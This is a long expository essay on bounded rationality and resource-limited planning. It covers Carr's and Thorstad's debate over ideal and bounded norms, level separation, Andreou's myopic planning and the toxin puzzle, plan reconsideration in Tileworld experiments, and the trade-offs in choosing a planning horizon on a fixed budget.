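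Carr goes further and argues that only ideal norms are "normatively robust", that is, they do not rest on convention, and what they mean does not depend on a contextual setting that has no correct value. She argues that bounded norms are not robust because someone has to choose which limitations to hold fixed. We usually excuse people for having limited memory and slow processing, but not for using unreliable heuristics or overrating their own driving. This difference is hard to explain, because overconfidence is about as common as forgetting, and people can improve their memory and logic with practice, just as they can reduce their biases.

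She also thinks convention shapes how we rank everything below the ideal. Suppose one person wants to see 23 quokkas with black noses before being 80 per cent confident that all quokkas have them, while another is satisfied with 19. The two rules may be equally good guides to the truth, but people who want to rely on each other's conclusions need to agree on one. Communities therefore settle on a manageable set of rules, though a different set might have served them just as well.

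Part of this case is weaker for planning than for belief. Carr observes that ordinary standards for belief aren't relaxed for one person's unusual weaknesses, and she takes this as a sign that they are conventional. But she says that in ethics and practical rationality, what someone ought to do clearly depends on what that individual can do. Choosing which limitations to hold fixed is still a problem for both plans and beliefs.

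### Two replies to Carr

Thorstad replies that bounded rationality need not involve convention. A theory can require an agent to think in whichever available way best promotes accurate beliefs, or value in general, and that requirement does not depend on any community's agreement.

Thorstad proposes that we hold an agent's cognitive architecture fixed and treat the rest of its thinking as open to assessment. The architecture consists of the parts of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. It includes the capacity of a person's working memory, but not the beliefs held there at a given moment. Limits on processing speed and storage therefore lower the standard the agent is held to. Delusional reasoning and an inflated view of one's own driving do not, because the same architecture could have produced something better. Thorstad does not claim that the line is perfectly sharp. He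 compares the distinction with the one between culpable and innocent ignorance, which most philosophers accept despite disagreeing about where to draw it.

Carr and Thorstad may disagree less than they seem to. Thorstad explains that a supporter of bounded norms can make either of two claims. The weaker claim is that ideal and bounded rationality are compatible kinds of assessment, and that we risk going wrong if we neglect the bounded kind. The stronger claim is that there is only one kind of rationality and it takes our limits into account. Carr can accept most of the weaker claim. Thorstad leans towards the stronger one but does not rely on it. "Ought implies can" does not establish the stronger claim by itself, because Carr's account explains how an ideal "ought" and a bounded "ought" can both be true of the same agent.

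*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, questions whether robustness favours ideal norms. It argues that anyone who wants robust norms has to check that the central results about ideal thinkers also hold in other contexts, and that we need the frameworks of non-ideal epistemology to capture the fundamental nature of norms for belief.

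The sixteen-path case shows why such a check is useful. An ideal reasoner never loses by working something out, because reasoning doesn't reduce its payoff. But if each examination reduces the payoff by 1, an agent limited to four examinations expects about 8.9 from searching and 10 from going Left immediately. "Work out whatever you can" is therefore good advice only for the ideal reasoner. In the reply, however, robustness seems to mean holding up across contexts, while Carr uses the word to mean independence from convention and context. A norm could have one property without the other, so the reply does not remove Carr's objection that someone must choose which limitations to fix.

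### When getting closer to the ideal makes things worse

Combining the two kinds of norm by telling limited agents to get as close to the ideal as they can may give bad advice. Suppose an agent in the sixteen-path case has no time to examine any path. The ideal agent would go Right and take the path with the 20. The limited agent can also go Right, but this is valuable only if it knows which path to take. It would have to pick one at random, for an expected value of 1.25. Going Left matches nothing in the ideal plan but yields 10.

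Hughes gives a similar example about belief. In it, a large body of evidence makes the probability of rain in Paris next Wednesday exactly 0.67745. An ideal thinker would believe exactly that. Hughes can tell only that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, and he thinks that is what he should believe. If he picked a five-digit figure to match the ideal thinker's precision, he would be guessing.

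Carr raises a related objection to theories that rank imperfect thinkers by their distance from the ideal. These theories count one person's probabilities as better than another's if they are at least as close to the ideal on every question and closer on some. Her counterexample is a man who leaps from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so an ideal reasoner may make it. By ordinary standards it looks like a lucky guess, and we call it irrational. The standards for a limited thinker therefore prohibit something that the ideal permits. Carr's explanation depends on her view that convention sets those standards. The sixteen-path example doesn't depend on that view, because the payoffs alone show that the closer imitation of the ideal is worse.

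### The mother who borrows too much

If bounded norms assess how an agent deliberates and ideal norms assess what it does, their verdicts can conflict. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) calls this the problem of rational irrationality. Its simplest example is a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, has at least three stars, offers breakfast and is within five miles of a conference. This is a sensible way to find a room, but it leads the traveller to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely acceptable one at the top of the price range. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that when deliberation is not worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", a conclusion most philosophers would like to avoid.

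Thorstad's most serious example involves a short planning horizon. A mother is busy at work and has to think about how to buy food, educate her children and keep the lights on. Her attention is limited, and it is rational for her to spend most of it on these immediate problems. She takes out a loan without thinking properly about repayment. She cannot repay it, and her family loses its home. She cares about next year as much as anyone does but has too little attention left to plan for it, so her short horizon does not come from a short-term objective.

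One way to avoid the conflict is to judge the act by the procedure that produced it. This is how Simon understood procedural rationality, and Thorstad calls it the orthodox answer among theorists of bounded rationality. If the mother deliberated rationally, taking the loan was rational. But people shown such a mistake don't normally defend the choice. They may say they had good reasons for not thinking longer, but they wish they had chosen differently.

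Thorstad also argues that this answer hides where a mistake occurred. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Checking every quick inference would be exhausting, so a sensible person accepts most of them unchecked and is occasionally wrong. Such a person seems to have managed their thinking reasonably but reasoned badly about the ball. If the belief that the ball costs 10 cents inherits its status from how the person managed their thinking, it counts as rational. A defender could say that acts and beliefs inherit their status only from the reasoning that directly produced them. That would give the right verdict on the ball, but the defender would then have to explain why inheritance stops there.

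Another response is to weaken the norm, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. This works well for small choices, such as which bottle of vinegar to buy. The philosopher Michael Slote applied the idea to a woman who asks a satisfactory price for her house when she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad objects that she is turning down free money, which she could give to charity if she didn't want it. The weaker norm doesn't help much with the mother either. If her own finances showed that she could not repay the loan, borrowing was not good enough, and her reasonable deliberation still led to a bad choice.

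Thorstad's own answer is to judge acts and ways of deliberating separately, an approach called level separation. An act, such as a booking, is rational if no alternative has higher expected utility. The same test applies to a way of deliberating, except that it also counts the time and effort spent thinking. By this standard, the mother deliberated rationally, but her decision to borrow was irrational. This resolves Knight's paradox, because no single thing is both rational and irrational. Thorstad judges both levels by what the agent could have expected at the time, so the eviction itself doesn't make taking the loan irrational.

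Distinguishing an act from the procedure that led to it matters when we decide how to treat people. Thorstad imagines someone who believes that people may justly lose their homes through their own irrational choices, but not otherwise. On this view, the mother has no claim to help if we judge her decision about the loan, but leaving her homeless is unfair if we judge how she divided her attention. Thorstad thinks the procedure usually deserves at least as much emphasis as the act.

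His argument that the loan was irrational is less secure. He says that her family can blame her for it, and that she could not be blameworthy if she had acted rationally. But her family might reasonably be upset about the loan without blaming her, since she was busy keeping them fed. Level separation doesn't need the claim about blame. On that view, the loan can be worse than her alternatives, while her blameworthiness depends on how she deliberated.

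Another objection is that level separation sets too high a standard for deliberation. In the discussion of Thorstad's later book that accompanies Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Z Quanbeck argues that such a demanding norm undermines Thorstad's attempt to show that apparently biased thinkers are often rational. If only the best way of deliberating counts, the mother must have divided her attention in the best possible way, which few people do. Thorstad allows in his 2022 paper that rationality might come in degrees, so that nearly optimal deliberation could be highly rational. This makes the standard less demanding but the verdict less definite. Level separation still has an advantage over the other two answers, because it lets us say both things that seem true of the mother.

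### Four things to assess in an AI agent

Unlike a person's working memory, an AI agent's inference budget is usually a setting that the deployer (the person or company that puts the agent to work) could have made larger. The agent also runs a program that someone else wrote or trained. We therefore have four things to assess: the act, the deliberation that led to it, the program, and the choice of budget.

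Suppose a company uses an AI agent to arrange freight. For each shipment, a carrier offers a quote that saves $1,000. One of sixteen other routes saves $2,000, and the rest save nothing. The agent already has the timetables it needs to find the best route, but nothing indicates in advance which one it is. The company limits the agent to four route checks per shipment, and each check costs $10 in computing. On half of the shipments, the quote stays open while the agent works. On the other half, which are rush shipments, the quote lapses as soon as the agent starts checking. Each quote is marked to show which kind it is, but the agent's program ignores this and always uses its checks.

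Today's quote stays open while the agent searches. The agent checks four routes, finds nothing and accepts the quote. A fifth route would have saved $2,000, so accepting the quote was $1,000 worse than the best available act. The agent's deliberation was not at fault, because with only four checks and no reason to favour any route, its best plan was to search and then fall back on the quote. That plan had an expected saving of about $1,214 after computing costs.

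The program, however, could be better. On a rush shipment, it gives up a certain $1,000 to search, and if it finds nothing, it has to pick one of the twelve unchecked routes at random. It averages about $589 on these shipments. A program that read the quote first would accept it on rush shipments and search on the others. That program would average $1,107 over both kinds of shipment, compared with $901 for the existing one.

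The choice of budget costs the company even more. With a limit of fifteen checks, the agent would always find the best route. It would need about 8.4 checks on average and save $1,916 per shipment.

| What we assess | What we compare it with | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The act | The best route for today's shipment | $1,000 |
| The deliberation | The best use of four checks on today's shipment | None |
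| The program | The best program with four checks, over all shipments | $206 per shipment |
| The choice of budget | A limit of fifteen checks, with the best program for each limit | $809 per shipment |

The verdicts on the program and the budget depend on each other. If the budget allowed fifteen checks, searching would be the right policy even on rush shipments, so the existing program would no longer be faulty. The verdict on the budget also depends on what else the company could do with the computation. If each check displaced $120 worth of other work, the company would do best to accept every quote immediately, and a limit of four checks would be too high.

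"Ought implies can" also applies differently to the agent and the company. The agent had no duty to make a fifth check because it could not make one, but the company could have allowed it, so the limit does not excuse the company. On Thorstad's test, a language model's trained parameters would count as architecture because they stay constant across tasks, but a token limit that the deployer can change would not. Thorstad also recognises limits that come from an agent's environment, and from the agent's side, a budget that someone else controls looks like one of these. We should treat the budget as fixed when we assess the agent and as changeable when we assess the deployer.

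The agent may be able to ask for more resources. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests that an agent near the end of its budget should ideally simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more resources. If the freight agent could easily request more checks, stopping after four without asking would be a fault in its deliberation.

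### Does judging by resources excuse bad outcomes?

Foster, a computer scientist, also suggests that we may need to judge the correctness of an agent's decision relative to the information, time and resources it had when it decided. On this view, an agent that fails to achieve its goal may still have behaved correctly if the failure was reasonable in the circumstances. Programmers, by contrast, normally ask whether a program's output meets a specification, and treat the resources it used as a separate matter.

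Judging an agent relative to its resources could excuse bad outcomes. If the freight company cut the limit to zero checks, the agent would accept every quote. Each decision would be correct relative to its resources, but the company would be $916 per shipment worse off than with fifteen checks. A deployer could give its agent an excellent record by keeping it short of computation. Judging decisions one at a time adds to the problem because, as Foster notes, AI agents can fail through a series of locally reasonable decisions that add up to a bad result.

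Some of Foster's other criteria do not become easier to meet when the budget shrinks. One is a safety envelope, a set of states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goal. Foster doubts that anyone could verify that every plan an agent might generate stays inside the envelope, and recommends enforcing the important limits through a small, separate mechanism that blocks forbidden actions. Another is regret, which measures how far the agent's result fell short of what the best policy with full information would have achieved, regardless of the agent's budget.

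Regret is stricter than ideal rationality because it also counts losses that come from missing information. In the lottery version of the sixteen-path case, for example, even an ideal reasoner goes Left and has a regret of 10. A large regret therefore means that something better was possible, but not necessarily that the agent, its developer or its deployer did anything wrong.

Under a resource-relative standard, an agent can also be at fault for risking permanent damage that it lacked the budget to rule out. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and doesn't have the budget to check whether a customer's database has a backup. The agent knows that it hasn't checked. Foster holds that an agent under uncertainty should prefer actions it can reverse and should need a stronger justification for those it cannot. By that rule, the agent should leave the database alone or ask for help, because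 its budget is too small to rule out a permanent loss.

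## Can a plan be rational if the agent has not thought it through?

An agent with too little time or computation to check a plan sometimes has to act on it unchecked. Andreou defends the stronger claim that an agent can rationally leave a plan unchecked even when it has plenty of time. She judges agents by instrumental rationality, which means reasoning well in pursuit of one's goals, whatever they are.

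### Andreou's argument

A myopic planner, in Andreou's sense, forms an intention without asking whether she will be able, or have reason, to carry it out. She need not discount the future, and Andreou leaves open whether discounting is rational. Her argument about myopic planning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can form an intention without predicting whether she will carry it out, as long as she isn't sure that she won't.
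2. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to predict her own conduct only when her goals call for the prediction.
3. Forming an intention sometimes serves an agent's goals whether or not she carries it out, and her goals then don't call for the prediction.
4. Therefore, an agent can sometimes form an intention without thinking it through and still be instrumentally rational, even if she has time to think.

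Some philosophers would reject the first premise because they hold that intending to do something involves believing that you probably will do it, or judging that it would be desirable. Andreou answers with two counterexamples. You can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that you are absent-minded enough to forget. If someone offers you $10 just for forming the intention to touch your nose, you can apparently form it without thinking that touching your nose would be good. She admits that these cases are not a full defence.

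To support the second premise, Andreou describes a belief-economizing agent, who predicts her own choices when, and only when, her goals require it. Suppose she is considering putting money into a bond fund. If the fund charges a large penalty for withdrawals within six months, she first works out whether she is likely to need the money in that time. If she can withdraw it freely, she neither works this out nor assumes an answer, because an unfounded assumption would be a mistake.

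Andreou tests the third premise on the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the money reaches your account in the morning, so you can keep it without drinking the toxin. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

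In *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, Fumagalli (2021) divides the usual answers into two camps. Localists judge an act by the payoffs still to come. They argue that by the afternoon the money is already yours, so drinking only makes you ill. You know this today, so you cannot rationally intend to drink. Globalists judge an act as part of a whole course of action. On their view, the best course you can successfully plan is to form the intention and then drink, so both steps are rational.

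Andreou points out that both camps assume that if drinking is irrational, a rational agent will foresee that she won't drink, and so will be unable to intend to. But a belief-economizing agent sees that the intention will earn her a million dollars whatever she does tomorrow, so she forms it without predicting what she will do. Drinking the toxin can therefore be irrational even though intending to drink it is not.

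Andreou's everyday examples are similar. On some evenings she intends to watch one television programme and then go to bed. If she can sleep late the next day, she doesn't ask whether she will stop at one, because staying up does little harm and she would rather stay up than miss television altogether. Once, while waiting anxiously for a bus she might already have missed, she swore to leave more time before important appointments. She didn't ask whether she would keep this resolution, because making it would do no harm even if she broke it.

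### Testing the argument

An agent can know that a prediction is unnecessary without making it, by comparing the possible results. If she intends to drink and then drinks, she gets a million dollars and a day's illness. If she intends to drink and then doesn't, she gets the million dollars without the illness. If she doesn't form the intention, she gets nothing. She is better off forming the intention whether or not she would then drink, so predicting whether she would drink could not change her choice.

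But this comparison brings her very close to the prediction. She has already noticed that the toxin will make her ill and that the money doesn't depend on drinking it. With one more short step, she would see that she will have no reason to drink. Andreou replies that a prediction requires further facts about the situation and about the agent herself, which the agent has no reason to look for. But the agent must also not stumble on the conclusion before midnight. A rational agent may miss it, but she can't plan to, because she can't deliberately avoid the conclusion unless she already suspects what it is.

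The argument also depends heavily on intentions that benefit the agent whether or not she carries them out. All three of Andreou's cases are of this kind, but many plans are not. Suppose joining a gym is worth £300 to someone who keeps going and loses £200 for someone who gives up. Joining is worthwhile on average only if the chance of keeping it up is above 40 per cent. If the chance is 80 per cent, joining is worth £200 on average. A perfect forecast would raise this to £240, because she would not join if it predicted that she would give up. She can therefore rationally skip a forecast that would take more than £40 worth of effort. But she has still relied on a rough prediction of her own conduct, the 80 per cent figure. Andreou's argument doesn't show that she could rationally skip that too, or that the busy mother was rational to take out a loan without thinking about repayment, since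 the loan served her goals only if she could repay it.

Andreou concedes that myopic planning may be impossible for some highly self-reflective agents. Suppose an agent knows that she is rational, knows the correct theory of rationality, and always has both in mind. If the theory implies that drinking the toxin is irrational, she will be sure that she won't drink it, so she can't form the intention and misses out on a million dollars. This doesn't undermine Andreou's conclusion, which requires only that some rational agents can plan myopically. The concession also matters less outside the toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, the agent can infer at once from the theory what she will do. But she can't infer from her rationality alone whether a second television programme will be worth watching, so even a very reflective agent could leave that question until later.

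If Fumagalli is right, an agent may not need to be myopic to win the million. He imagines a version of the puzzle in which the agent must intend to give back just $1 of it. He thinks it absurd to say that no one can rationally form this intention, and concludes that an agent can have reason both to form it and to act on it, depending on how much control she has over her intentions. She could then foresee that she will pay. A localist can reply that the agent still gains nothing by handing over the dollar, however small the loss. The example makes the localist answer seem harder to accept but doesn't refute it.

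### Plans that leave gaps

A plan can save computation before it is complete, which gives researchers who design planning agents another reason not to work everything out in advance. Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack based a design for artificial agents on this idea in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, illustrates it with someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend. The person decides to buy food, cook pasta on Saturday and make a salad on Sunday. The plan includes cheese but doesn't specify how many grams, or whether the pasta or the oil goes into the trolley first.

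The settled parts of a plan determine what the agent needs to think about next. Because it intends to cook pasta, it has to work out how to get the ingredients. It also ignores, by default, any option that conflicts with the plan, such as an invitation to spend Saturday in another town. Bratman and his colleagues call this filtering, and it spares the agent from evaluating most of the options that come up.

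Filtering works well only if the agent usually does what it intends, which casts doubt on Andreou's third premise. An intention that would otherwise be harmless can leave the agent worse off if the agent uses it to rule out other options. Suppose someone intends to spend Saturday writing and therefore turns down a trip to the coast without considering it. If she would have realized with a moment's thought that she never writes on Saturdays, she has given up the trip for writing she probably won't do.

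The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* that a realistic agent cannot aim to find the best plan. In his view, agents should choose actions by choosing plans that contain them, but they can't simply rank plans by expected value, partly because plans differ in how much they cover. A plan to buy bread and repair the roof may have a higher expected value than a plan to buy bread, but the two plans don't conflict. An agent can nearly always add something worthwhile to a plan, so there may be no best plan.

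Pollock's alternative is locally global planning. The agent keeps one overall plan and improves it piece by piece, judging each change by its effect on the whole. It can start with a rough plan and act on it before it is complete. This method can miss improvements that require several changes at once. Suppose a trip by train with a hotel near the station is worth 10, a trip by car with a country hotel is worth 14, and either mixture is worth 6. An agent that starts with the train and the station hotel and tries one change at a time will keep that plan. To find the better trip, it has to consider both changes together, which takes more computation.

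### When to reopen a settled plan

An agent that never considered options that conflict with its plans would miss some very good ones. Bratman, Israel and Pollack therefore included an override, which lets certain options past the filter. In Cariani's example, someone has already bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a musical in New York when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. The override puts the concert back among the options the agent considers, but the agent may still keep the original plan. The 1988 design doesn't specify which options should get through.

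Cariani argues that the override must take much less computation than full deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well reconsider everything all the time. The override will sometimes be wrong, because a test that took so little computation and always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. This counts against a rule that compares the overall desirability of the two options, since most of deliberation is working out overall desirability.

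Cariani's proposal is to reopen a plan when an alternative is much better on at least one factor that the agent can assess at almost no cost. If dᵢ is an option's score on factor i, the alternative gets through when, for some such factor,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is the margin that the agent requires for that factor. If the margins are $200 for price and 100 miles for distance, a concert that is $150 cheaper and 200 miles nearer gets through because of the distance.

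An agent following this rule can overlook an option whose advantages are small but numerous. Suppose there are ten factors, each with a margin of 5, and an option's overall value is the sum of its scores. The agent never considers an option that is 4 better on every factor, and so 40 better overall, but it fully considers one that is 6 better on one factor and far worse on the others. The agent could treat the total as a further factor, but only if it could estimate the total with little computation. Cariani has not tested the proposal, and calls for simulations that compare it with its rivals.

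### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Researchers have tested simpler rules for reopening plans in the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which a robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear while the robot thinks or moves, so it can miss a chance to score while deliberating. Pollack and Ringuette (1990, *Introducing the Tileworld*) built the simulation so that an experimenter could vary both the world and the robot's way of reasoning. They expected the best way of reasoning to depend largely on the kind of world.

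Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the simulation's clock, and others did so after a fixed number of ticks. As Cariani reports the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time reconsidering, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

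Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment in a more complicated Tileworld, where the robot also had to keep itself fueled and could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing a plan, while the least committed agent stopped to assess every change it noticed. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks each per combination.

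The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate. Its advantage grew and then shrank as the world changed faster. Pollack attributes this to two effects of speed. In a faster world, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so filtering helps more. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity hurts its score more. She also found that beyond a certain point, more commitment did not improve an agent's score.

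Pollack presents her results as a replication of Kinny and Georgeff's, but in her experiment the cautious agent never outscored the other one. One possible reason is that Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered at fixed times, while Pollack's filter had an override for options that looked important enough. Another is that both of her agents scored very badly in the world that changed fastest, which left little room for a difference. Either way, the benefit of not rethinking a plan depended on how quickly the world changed, and we cannot infer from a grid whose holes have known values where that benefit would peak in an office or a market.

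### Ignoring effects that nobody can predict

Sometimes most of what is at stake in a plan lies in the part the agent hasn't examined. Getting up early instead of sleeping in changes whom a person meets and how much they get done, and the effects could continue for centuries. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) considers the view that, for most options, most of the expected value lies in such long-term effects. If this is right, everyday decisions look impossible, because we usually don't know whether an option's long-term effects are good or bad, or how large they are, and a serious attempt to model them would take years, much longer than we have to decide.

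Thorstad and Mogensen reject one way out, which is to assume that unknown long-term effects cancel because good ones are as likely as bad ones. That might be reasonable if we had no evidence, but usually we have a little. Someone who gets up early will probably be more productive, and there is some chance that the extra work will have a lasting influence. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all such considerations balanced exactly. Gathering more evidence doesn't solve the problem either, because its own long-term effects are just as obscure, and no one thinks we must do research before getting out of bed.

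Their own solution relies on judging an agent's way of deciding separately from the act it chooses. We may know how the agent should choose even when we can't say which act is best. They think that a person with a billion dollars to give away should study the long-term effects in detail. A person with $500 should hand the decision to a larger organisation if possible, and otherwise do a quick version of the same study. A person deciding when to get up should think briefly about the near future and gather no evidence. Simple procedures like these save effort, and can be more accurate than complicated ones when the information is unreliable.

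The obvious objection is that these procedures ignore whatever matters most. Suppose sleeping in is better than getting up by 1 in the short run, while one of the two is better by 1,000 in the long run and the person has no idea which. If they choose by the short run, they gain the 1 and get the long run right about half the time. If an hour's research could raise their chance of getting the long run right from 50 to 51 per cent, it would add 10 on average, far more than the short-run gain they might give up. Ignoring the long run is therefore reasonable only if the person can't improve those odds with a reasonable amount of effort. That is plausible for the time on an alarm clock but not for a gift of a billion dollars, which fits Thorstad and Mogensen's verdicts. But they also say that we have some evidence about the long-term effects of everyday choices, so to justify ignoring it they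 need the further claim that we can't tell which option it favours.

*Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a separate objection to Thorstad and Mogensen's point about accuracy. It questions why a simple rule that works on a small scale should also work over the very long term. Their example of a successful rule is to predict that a tennis player whose name you recognise will beat one whose name you don't. Researchers can check that rule against match results, but nobody has a record of how simple rules perform over a thousand years. Thorstad and Mogensen can still argue that such rules save effort, which doesn't depend on having that record. That argument would show that a person had no better way to decide when to get up, but it would give no reason to think that the effects they ignored were small.

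## How far ahead to look on a fixed budget

An agent that can predict nothing about the long-term effects of its options has no reason to plan for them. The choice is less clear for most agents, because they can predict the next step well, the tenth badly and the hundredth hardly at all, and they have a limited inference budget for the whole calculation.

### What each extra step costs

Looking one step further lets an agent consider the rewards at that step, but the agent must also rely on its model of the world for another step and divide the same budget among more paths.

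Model errors build up because each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε, adding up the discrepancies over all possible states. A proof in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) shows that the forecast of where the agent will be is then off by at most ε after one step, 2ε after two, and so on. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the forecast of the total over H steps is wrong by at most

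0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = ε × H(H − 1)/2

With ε = 0.01, that comes to 0.45 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and 49.5 out of a possible 100 over a hundred steps.

Errors sometimes build up more slowly than this. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) considers an agent that plans with a simplified model of what its sensors will report. In dark regions, where there is nothing to sense, the agent never uses that model, so no error builds up.

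*Certified World Models* (2026) reports a test on Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to swing itself upright. One learned model of the arm gave usable predictions for 82 steps, but the agent did best when it planned 41 steps ahead. With another model, the figures were 156 and 78. Plans of 164 steps or more always failed. The best horizon can therefore be well inside the predictable range, though a single task is not enough to show that half that range is the right horizon elsewhere.

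Planning further ahead also leaves fewer simulations for each path. Suppose an agent has two actions at each step and can run 1,000 simulations. If it plans five steps ahead, there are 32 paths and it can try each about 31 times, which averages out much of the luck. At ten steps there are 1,024 paths, and it can try each about once. At fifteen steps there are 32,768, and it can try only about 3 per cent of them.

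### A bound on the loss

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, express the trade-off in one formula. Their agent learns from experience how its actions change the state, then computes the policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) that is best under the learned model. The agent's goal has a true discount factor, γ₀, but the agent may plan with a smaller planning factor, γ. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a planning factor of 0.96 gives 25 steps and 0.99 gives 100. Lowering γ shortens the agent's lookahead without changing its goal.

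The loss is how much less the agent earns than the best policy would, measured in the real world with the true discount factor, from whichever starting state makes the gap largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how many times the agent has observed each action in each state. The rewards are known and never negative. |Π| is the number of policies that, given those rewards and planning factor γ, would be best under at least one possible way that actions change the state.

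The expression before the plus sign is the truncation term. It equals R times the difference between 1/(1 − γ₀) and 1/(1 − γ), which is the most reward an agent can overlook by planning with the lower factor. It shrinks to zero as γ rises to γ₀.

The rest is the estimation term, which grows with γ. For any one policy, an average over n observations is probably close to the truth. But the agent picks whichever policy looks best, so the guarantee has to cover every policy it might pick, which is why the term includes |Π|. The 2 is there because the agent may overrate the policy it picks and also underrate the best one. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the size of the totals the agent is estimating, and the other comes from errors at one step carrying over to later steps.

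Jiang and colleagues prove that |Π|, the number of policies that could be best, never falls as the planning factor γ rises. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards count, so exactly one policy can be best if there are no ties. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best when γ is high enough, provided the top reward isn't available in every state. A long horizon therefore gives the agent more ways to overfit, by choosing a policy that looks good only because of quirks in its data.

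If the true discount factor is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, the bound becomes 100 − x + 2ex², where x is 1/(1 − γ) and e is the estimation factor (the square root in the formula). The bound is lowest at x = 1/(4e), or at x = 100 if 1/(4e) is greater than 100.

| Planning factor | Truncation term | Bound with e = 0.01 | Bound with e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 92 | 90.2 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 87.5 | 76.25 |
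| 0.98 | 50 | 100 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

With an estimation factor of 0.01, the bound is lowest at a planning factor of 0.96. With an estimation factor of 0.001, it is lowest at 0.99, which is the agent's true factor, so the agent should plan with that. The calculation holds the estimation factor e fixed, but e rises slowly with γ because |Π| does. Allowing for that would lower the best planning factor a little.

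Such bounds are very loose. No policy can lose more than 100 in this example, so a bound of 87.5 rules out almost nothing and a bound of 200 rules out nothing. Reaching e = 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, in a problem with ten states and two actions, would take about 68,000 observations of each action in each state. On the randomly generated problems in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the bound was lowest at a planning factor of 0 when there were fewer than 50,000 samples, and at the true factor when there were more than 900,000. The formula helps explain why the best horizon grows with the amount of data, but it is too loose to use for choosing a horizon.

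### What happened in the experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. They gave the agent between 5 and 50 ten-step records of random behaviour, and repeated this 1,000 times for each problem and amount of data. Fifty records contain only about 25 observations of each action in each state.

In the problem plotted in detail, the loss fell as the planning factor rose from zero, then rose again before the factor reached its true value. More data lowered the loss and moved its minimum towards longer horizons. Averaged over all the problems, the best planning factor increased with more data but stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of about three steps. The shorter horizon helped even though the agent had enough computation to solve its model exactly with a longer one.

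However, these problems suit short horizons. Each action leads at random to one of five of the ten possible states, and rewards are everywhere, so the effects of a poor choice soon fade. The direction of the result probably generalizes better than the specific figure of three steps.

They also tried a case where the agent has an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully. The agent was a simulated rover that collects rock samples. It planned with UCT, a widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search that gives more simulations to moves that have done well so far. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision, an intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth rose with the number of simulations. Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, but they tested depths only up to about 20.

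Like more data, correct prior knowledge of how the world works can lengthen an agent's best horizon. In *POMRL* (2022), an agent that gave more weight to such knowledge lost less and did best with a higher planning factor.

### Estimating what lies past the edge

Jiang and colleagues' agent gives late rewards less weight. An agent can instead stop searching after a few steps and use a value function to estimate the rest. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the standard guarantee. If the value function is never wrong by more than ε, then searching D steps ahead with an accurate model gives an estimate of the current state's value that is wrong by less than

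γᴰ × ε

If the value function is perfect, ε is zero and looking one step ahead is enough. Otherwise, the benefit of searching further depends on how patient the agent is. At a discount factor of 0.9, searching seven more steps halves the bound on the error. At 0.99, halving it takes 69 more steps, and with two actions per step no computer could search every path that far. A patient agent can therefore often gain more by improving its value function than by searching deeper.

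Small errors in the value function can still cause large losses. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) cites a result that an agent looking one step ahead loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) in total, where ε is the largest error in the value function and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 198 times ε, because the agent can make a slightly wrong choice at every step.

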